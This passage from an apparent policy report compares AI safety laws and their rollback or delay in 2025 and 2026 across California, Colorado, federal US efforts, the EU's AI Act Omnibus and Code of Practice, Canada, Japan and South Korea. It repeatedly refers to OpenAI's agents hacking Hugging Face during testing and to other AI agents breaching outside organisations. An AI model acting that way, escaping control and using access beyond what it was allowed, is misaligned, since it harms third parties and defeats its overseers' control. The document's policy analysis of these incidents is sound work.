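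California legislators also proposed outside checks on AI in 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, which would create a public register of AI auditors.

The penalties are small. California's maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

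### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in effect for about six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack was the kind of event people usually mean by "loss of control", but the law did not cover it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

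The definitions probably explain the gap. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or physically injures someone, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A company must also report a model that deceives it, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A break-in that exposes another company's data but injures nobody can therefore go unreported.

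California sued OpenAI over the attack anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported on 16 November that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the company had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law applies to businesses in general and does not require 50 casualties. If Bonta wins, general law will have covered a loss of control that the specialised statute did not, but a court has yet to decide whether carelessly testing a dangerous model is a public nuisance.

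A complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, is closer to what SB 53 was written for. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is unproven, but breaking such a promise had no legal consequence under the Seoul commitments.

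OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would close much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

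### Colorado's law against discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which the other three laws leave out. It applied to "high-risk" systems, those that are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as people's education, jobs or health care. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Companies that used the systems had to manage the risk and assess the impact every year. An employer that ranked job applicants with such software, for example, would have had to check regularly whether it put older people at a disadvantage.

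These duties never took effect. The legislature first moved their start from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain its chatbot Grok to express Colorado's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quoted Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon as saying it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

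xAI's argument about speech seems overstated, because the law's main duties concerned systems used in important decisions, and most of what a chatbot tells its users has no part in one. The Justice Department raised a harder problem. If unequal results count as discrimination, a company has a reason to adjust its results by race or sex, which may itself be discrimination. The law's defenders could reply that its definition covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful.

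No court settled the question. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notice, which roughly means telling people when AI is used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the repeal, but Colorado already had doubts before xAI sued.

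On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado's law, the focus of this effort, had already been repealed. The statement could still deter other states from passing similar laws.

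### Four attempts to override the states

The first and broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress put into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. By then, Trump had ended the federal reporting duty and no state had passed a law on frontier models, so the moratorium might have left the United States without a binding duty on catastrophic risk until 2035 unless Congress created one. Colorado's law would also have been at risk, and people harmed by biased software would have had to rely on older civil rights law.

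Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In principle, any AI law could qualify as onerous. The best-known targets since then have been rules against discrimination and against sexual deepfakes. In August 2026 the department backed xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, even though Trump had signed a federal law against such images in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

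The White House also opposed a Utah bill on catastrophic risk. The bill, proposed by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a state senate leader that the bill was "unfixable". It had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration objected only to "woke" rules, since the Utah bill closely resembled SB 53.

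Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the third attempt on 4 June 2026, when they published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the suspension.

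In July the two sponsors introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that treated the risks quite differently from Trump's order. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone general laws, state rules for the companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. Much of a law like Colorado's could therefore survive, at least the part that applied to employers and hospitals. States would lose most of their power to regulate the risks of misuse and loss of control, but the bill would impose federal duties instead, which neither the moratorium nor the order did.

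Trahan changed course after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would override state laws weaker than the federal law and leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. At the start of December 2026 none of this was law, and no court had struck down a state AI law at the request of Trump's task force.

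### The case for one national rule

Much of the public case for a single standard has come from CCIA, a technology trade group. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its head, Matt Schruers, argues that differing definitions and conflicting requirements burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. He gives the example of laws that require a website to verify its users' ages while restricting the data it would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

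CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

The cost argument is weakest for the laws on catastrophic risk. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still see an "emerging patchwork", and a developer must now deal with three regulators and two reporting deadlines, but that costs a large company little. A better argument for a federal rule is that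 the harm from an engineered pathogen or a runaway agent would cross state lines. Even Fiefia, who opposes a broad override, would leave such catastrophic risks to the federal government. States have also allowed for federal rules. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and the Illinois draft would accept compliance with federal rules only if they also require comparable audits.

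Opponents of the federal override mostly object to what would replace the state laws and when. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Fiefia considers a three-year freeze too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". SB 53 supports his point, since events had exposed a gap in the 2025 law by the following July. California can amend its law within months, whereas Congress has not yet passed one of its own.

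Trahan's floor would keep that flexibility, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are stricter. New York's act requires incident reports within 72 hours but does not require audits. If a federal law required audits and allowed 15 days for reports, New York's act would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits, and a court might have to compare the two laws one requirement at a time.

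## The European Union's simplification of its AI rules

EU officials kept using the word "safety" after 2024, but they dropped or postponed some AI safety rules. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on compensation for harm caused by AI. In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by a year or more and loosened several smaller requirements. Officials called this "simplification", their term for cutting, merging or delaying rules to reduce the burden on firms. Over the same period, the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the EU added two bans. The delays therefore mostly affected rules on product failures and discrimination, while those on misuse and loss of control went ahead.

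### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. The Act requires companies to prevent harm, and the directive would have helped people claim compensation for harm that still occurred.

Someone who claims compensation outside a contract usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused them damage. That is hard when an AI system was involved, because the company holds the records and even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular output. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the proposed directive would have let courts compel AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The claimant would have had to show that the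 company breached a duty of care, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between breach and output unless the company disproved it.

In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the member states an updated version of the AI liability directive that put more responsibility on companies that use AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

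US Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on the same day, so the withdrawal looked like a concession to him. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. There is good evidence for this, since France had questioned the directive before the American election and Parliament's internal market committee thought it premature and unnecessary. But agreement was still possible. The Polish government, which chaired the member states' talks in early 2025, wanted to continue, and Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, had only just begun. Kroet (2025) reported that he called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

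How much people lost depends on the kind of harm. The EU had already revised its Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The revised version covers software, including AI, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The law firm Reed Smith thought this directive and ordinary civil law should suffice. That is probably right for a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program.

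But the revised directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* pointed out that the withdrawn directive would have made it easier to sue over AI discrimination in recruitment, and nothing has replaced that help.

Liability became an issue again in 2026, after AI agents hacked outside organisations. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, warned of "legislative gaps" on liability, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told the same reporters that if a developer sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

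### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In the EU, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first big group of high-risk duties would have started.

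| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
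| Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay is much longer than the table shows. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. The Omnibus postponed this cut-off along with the duties. It also made clear that once a single unit has been lawfully sold before the cut-off, the maker can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations. Hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but companies now have a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones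 that would make a product fairer.

The Omnibus softened other requirements without removing them:

- Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- Some systems have a use on the high-risk list but escape the category because their makers judge that they pose no significant risk. The Commission wanted to stop registering these in a public database. The final law keeps the registration but asks for less information.
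- AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery leaves the main part of the AI Act. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
- Small and medium-sized firms may use simpler documentation, and somewhat larger ones now pay lower maximum fines.

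By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's duties. The Omnibus bars it from lowering the overall level of protection, but the Commission itself will judge what counts as equivalent.

One change makes it easier to combat discrimination. A company can't readily check whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group unless it knows the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts using such information. The original Act made an exception for the makers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends the exception to companies that use those systems and to other AI developers, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but does not require them to check for it.

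The changes also require national bodies that enforce equality law to request documents under the Act through the authority that supervises AI products. That authority must help them without undue delay, but the extra step could slow requests if the authority is overworked. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

### The bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material

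The Omnibus also bans certain AI systems, a measure that Parliament's negotiators secured and the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after sexually explicit manipulated images made with its chatbot Grok appeared on the platform.

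A developer breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes and the developer has no adequate safeguards. A photo editor sold for holiday pictures would be illegal if it undressed people whenever a user asked. If the developer had installed up-to-date filters and a user got around them with an elaborate trick, the user would be breaking the law, and the developer would have to take reasonable steps to correct the flaw. The ban does not cover cartoons or ordinary swimwear pictures.

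The law's title describes it as a simplification, but it adds these new protections for privacy and dignity. They go further than the American federal law of 2025, which punishes people who publish such images but does not ban the tools. They also show that EU legislators were willing to add heavy duties where the harm was visible and the victims were easy to picture.

### A rejected job applicant in 2027

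Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job at a private firm in February 2027. The firm ranks applications with software that has learned from the firm's past decisions to mark down people with career gaps, which puts mothers at a disadvantage. The firm rejects her.

Under the original timetable, the software's maker would have had to examine its training data for bias, document how the system worked and design it so that a person could oversee it. The employer would have had to tell the applicant that it was using a high-risk system, keep the system's logs and have a competent person supervise it. She could have asked for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. These requirements would not have guaranteed a fair result, since makers of hiring software assess their own compliance. If the maker had first sold the software before August 2026 and not changed it significantly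 since, she would have had none of these protections, because older systems were exempt.

Under the amended timetable, neither company has these duties until December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses that the delay covers. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these don't apply yet, so she probably can't rely on it. If she applies again in 2029 and the firm still uses the software unaltered, she will have no more protection than in 2027.

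EU equality law already forbids what happened to her, because it bans hiring criteria that look neutral but put women at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In the 2012 *Meister* case, the EU's highest court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. Data protection law gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision made entirely by software, but the employer may answer that a recruiter made the final choice.

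Her right to equal treatment is the same under all three. The AI Act requires the maker to look for bias before anyone is rejected. Without it, she has to find the bias herself, and she may not know that any software was involved. The withdrawn liability directive could have helped her obtain evidence, but not by February 2027, because member states would have had two years to put it into national law.

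### The case for delay and the evidence on costs

The Commission had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards in time and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the details to the standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess how much testing for bias was enough, and perhaps pay to do it again once the standards were published.

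The lateness of the standards is a good argument for some delay, but a weaker one for the exemption, which continues to shield older systems after the standards exist. The Omnibus's preamble also claims that its changes do not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to believe in the case of the rejected applicant. The governments that voted for the delay were also partly to blame for the standards being late.

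In November 2025 more than 100 civil society groups, including the campaign network European Digital Rights, called the wider digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of the criticism concerned changes to data protection law, which were also in the package. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle, but in January 2026 they opposed the plans to end the registration of self-exempted systems and to drop companies' duty to train staff. Legislators restored both requirements in weaker form, so the objections had some effect.

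The evidence on costs is thin. The Omnibus's preamble describes the burden as "heavier than expected" but gives no figure. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study done for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 or more. In 2025 the Commission predicted that its whole digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

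All of these are forecasts, because the high-risk duties have never applied and nobody has been able to measure what they cost or how much harm they prevent. Companies did spend money preparing for them, and the consultations cited in the preamble may well have recorded real complaints. But complaints from firms that would benefit from a delay are weak evidence of how much the duties cost, and the EU has postponed applying them, which would have produced better evidence.

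### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the main duties for general-purpose models. These began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The extra duties on systemic risk apply only to the most capable models.

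On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that shows developers how to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and campaigners. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it complies. The "Safety and Security" chapter is for the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025).

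The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, asks signatories to go through four steps before releasing such a model:

1. identify the systemic risks that the model could create;
2. analyse each one;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company has set and justified in advance;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

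Companies must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones, and report their risk assessments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, including the weakness that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But a regulator now sees the reasoning and can punish companies that fail to meet the underlying legal duties.

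According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include discrimination.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the EU's most ambitious safety text, came out in November 2024 and included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By March 2025 the drafters had moved it to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also left out numerical performance indicators and relied on stronger reporting commitments instead. In the final version, signatories have to consider a broader set of risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as public health, safety, public security,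 fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company must therefore ask whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk is not systemic, a choice it does not have with biological weapons.

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is a small piece of evidence against the view that companies object most to safety rules.

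### The Commission's first use of its powers

For a year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's law on frontier models allows at most $1 million per violation.

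The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor their models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have their paperwork ready.

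By September the Commission's tone was sharper. After the Hugging Face attack, a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He added that the Commission was building secure facilities to test models itself. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the safety requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", Virkkunen said. No American or British minister had made loss of control so plainly central to an enforcement case.

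Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because both happened during testing and the rules apply only to models already on the market. The four members of Parliament who complained about liability share this worry. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. This reading fits the Act's purpose, since a rule against loss of control would be of little use if it excluded the period when developers are most likely to lose it. But it also means that a company would have no duty under the Act while it was testing carelessly, and would have one only after the damage was done. If the EU's courts accept the Commission's reading, the Act will cover a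 type of incident that California's law missed.

Money and access may limit enforcement more than the law does. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act overall. The whole office has about 125 staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American government restricted its export, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. Britain's institute, which has no power to demand access, saw the model before its release.

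The transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes also took effect in August, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on marking AI-made content.

### The position for each risk

The table compares the EU in early December 2026 with the end of 2024, when none of the AI Act's duties applied yet. "Practice" has therefore not declined for any risk. The losses are protections the EU promised and then withdrew or postponed.

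| Risk | Wording | Mandate | Instrument | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Kept, under "safety and security" | Kept; AI Office supervises developers | In force on schedule; fines possible since August 2026 | Requests for information; slow access to some American models |
| Loss of control | Kept, and more prominent after the incidents of 2026 | Kept; one of four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess | In force on schedule; reach during testing disputed | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over specific incidents |
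| Product failures | "Safety" kept, alongside "simplification" | Kept, with a narrower definition of safety components; machinery moved to its own law | Postponed to August 2028 for most regulated products; product liability extended to software | No enforcement of the high-risk duties yet |
| Discrimination and other harm to rights | Kept | Kept for high-risk systems; secondary in the Code | Postponed to December 2027, with older systems exempt; liability directive withdrawn; new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material | Left to existing equality and data protection law; no known request to developers about discrimination |
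| Manipulation and false information | Kept | Kept; harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025; labels since August 2026, with a short delay for older systems | Code on labelling signed by more than 180 organisations |

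## Other governments from 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence for a general retreat comes from the United States, Britain, the EU and the summits. Kraus extended the claim to the Pacific in a single sentence, noting that Japan had passed a bill to promote AI and that some commentators found South Korea's new law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU AI Act. But neither country had a general AI law before, so even a light one is an addition, though it may disappoint people who wanted a strict one.

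Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, observe that innovation and growth already dominated the first generation of national AI plans. The second generation gives more weight to safety frameworks, as well as to computing power, data and talent. An emphasis on growth is therefore weak evidence that a government has stopped addressing a risk.

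### Canada

A planned AI law in Canada failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. The federal government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. According to the law firm Blakes, the act would have created a commissioner for AI and made it an offence to supply or use a system likely to cause serious harm. According to openparliament.ca, a website that tracks Parliament, it would also have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and allowed the minister to order them to produce records.

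The act dealt mainly with product failures and discrimination. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) defines harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or their economic loss. Injuries caused by a model that escaped its operators would have met this definition, but it better suits harm from a faulty medical tool or a lending program.

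The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session and all unfinished bills. A committee was still going through the text clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm. The prorogation came two weeks before Donald Trump took office and a month before the Paris summit, so the bill's death is weak evidence of any international change of mood.

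The decision not to revive the bill is stronger evidence of a retreat. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, promised in his first speech to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* reported that he would focus his regulatory work on privacy and data protection. He said the old bill was "not gone", but the government had to re-examine it. He also said that international constraints on AI had not worked, that the United States and China had no desire to accept any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone.

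A year later, the Canadian government was writing about safety again. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls for a "safety-first approach grounded in law" and puts protection first among its six pillars. The government argued that people would not adopt a technology they considered dangerous, which makes safety a means to competitiveness. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI, and the government wanted 60 per cent by 2034. Canada had come 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI, and half of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity.

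The protection chapter of Canada's AI strategy lists biased algorithms, deepfakes, election misinformation, misuse of personal data, and cyber and national security threats from advanced systems. It does not list loss of control or biological weapons. The government promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. It also planned a certification scheme to help buyers recognise trustworthy products. *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (Global News, 2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details".

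Two bills introduced that June would replace part of what Canada lost. Bill C-34 is mainly about children and social media, but it also covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026), their operators would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and disclose when they report a user who intends to hurt themselves or someone else. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* puts the top administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences. The duties would apply only to services that are large enough or that the cabinet designates.

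Bill C-36, on privacy, would require organisations to be transparent when they use automated systems for significant decisions about people, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). The lapsed act would have better protected someone whose loan application is rejected by a biased program, because it would have required the people responsible for the program to reduce the bias. A transparency rule would mostly just let the applicant know that a program was used.

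Neither set of duties was binding when Parliament returned in the autumn. Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" in September, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, but Griffin (2026) reported in *'Waiting too long'* that C-34 was still awaiting its second reading debate as of 23 October. Canada's older directive on automated decisions applies only to federal departments.

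Solomon's position on loss of control changed a great deal. After the Hugging Face attack, he said that concerns about "frontier models slipping out of control" were real, though not new, and that safe AI would need "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation". Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers, which would test models before release to check that they do what they are supposed to do. When reporters asked about Trump's wish to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Solomon replied that Canadians were "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things".

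Canada has funded AI safety work, but the global safety board does not yet exist. The government is putting C$150 million into LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation for building safer AI, alongside €100 million from Germany. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) also lists a potentially much larger investment, a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere. On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, Solomon announced another C$2 million for the safety institute to research cyber defence and the security of AI agents. He called the global board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

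### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025, and the act was fully in force by September. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures but face no penalty for refusing.

The act's principles state that improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The act directs the government to investigate cases in which AI has damaged people's rights and to give guidance, but officials must rely on other laws to force a change to a harmful product. The act does not mention bias or loss of control by name.

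In early 2024, a group of members of Japan's governing party drafted a law with duties and penalties for developers of the largest AI models. It never became a government bill, so dropping it hardly counts as withdrawing planned rules, but the draft shows that Japanese politicians had discussed binding duties before they chose voluntary ones.

Japan's institute kept "safety" in its name. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), written by staff at the institute, describes a map it uses to sort AI safety activities into fifteen categories. The map draws on the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Declaration, although later G7 and summit texts had moved far from both. One category covers risks in critical infrastructure, dual-use technology and autonomous agents, along with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Others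 cover personal data, red-team tests and labels for AI-made content. Discrimination has no category of its own; the closest is data quality, which is meant to suppress harmful outputs.

The same researchers had five language models compare the research agenda of Britain's AISI with nine other policy documents, including Biden's order, Trump's action plan and a translation of South Korea's law. Similarity was consistently low on the labelling of AI-made content and comparatively high on safety science and international cooperation. This fits the view that the institutes share a technical core but differ on AI's effects on society. The evidence is thin, though, because the models' scores differed from those of human experts by between one and two points on average, on a scale from zero to five.

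South Korea went further than Japan. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has three main groups of duties:

- Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-made content, with clear notice for deepfakes.
- Operators of high-impact systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, provide explanations where technically possible, keep records and have people oversee the system.
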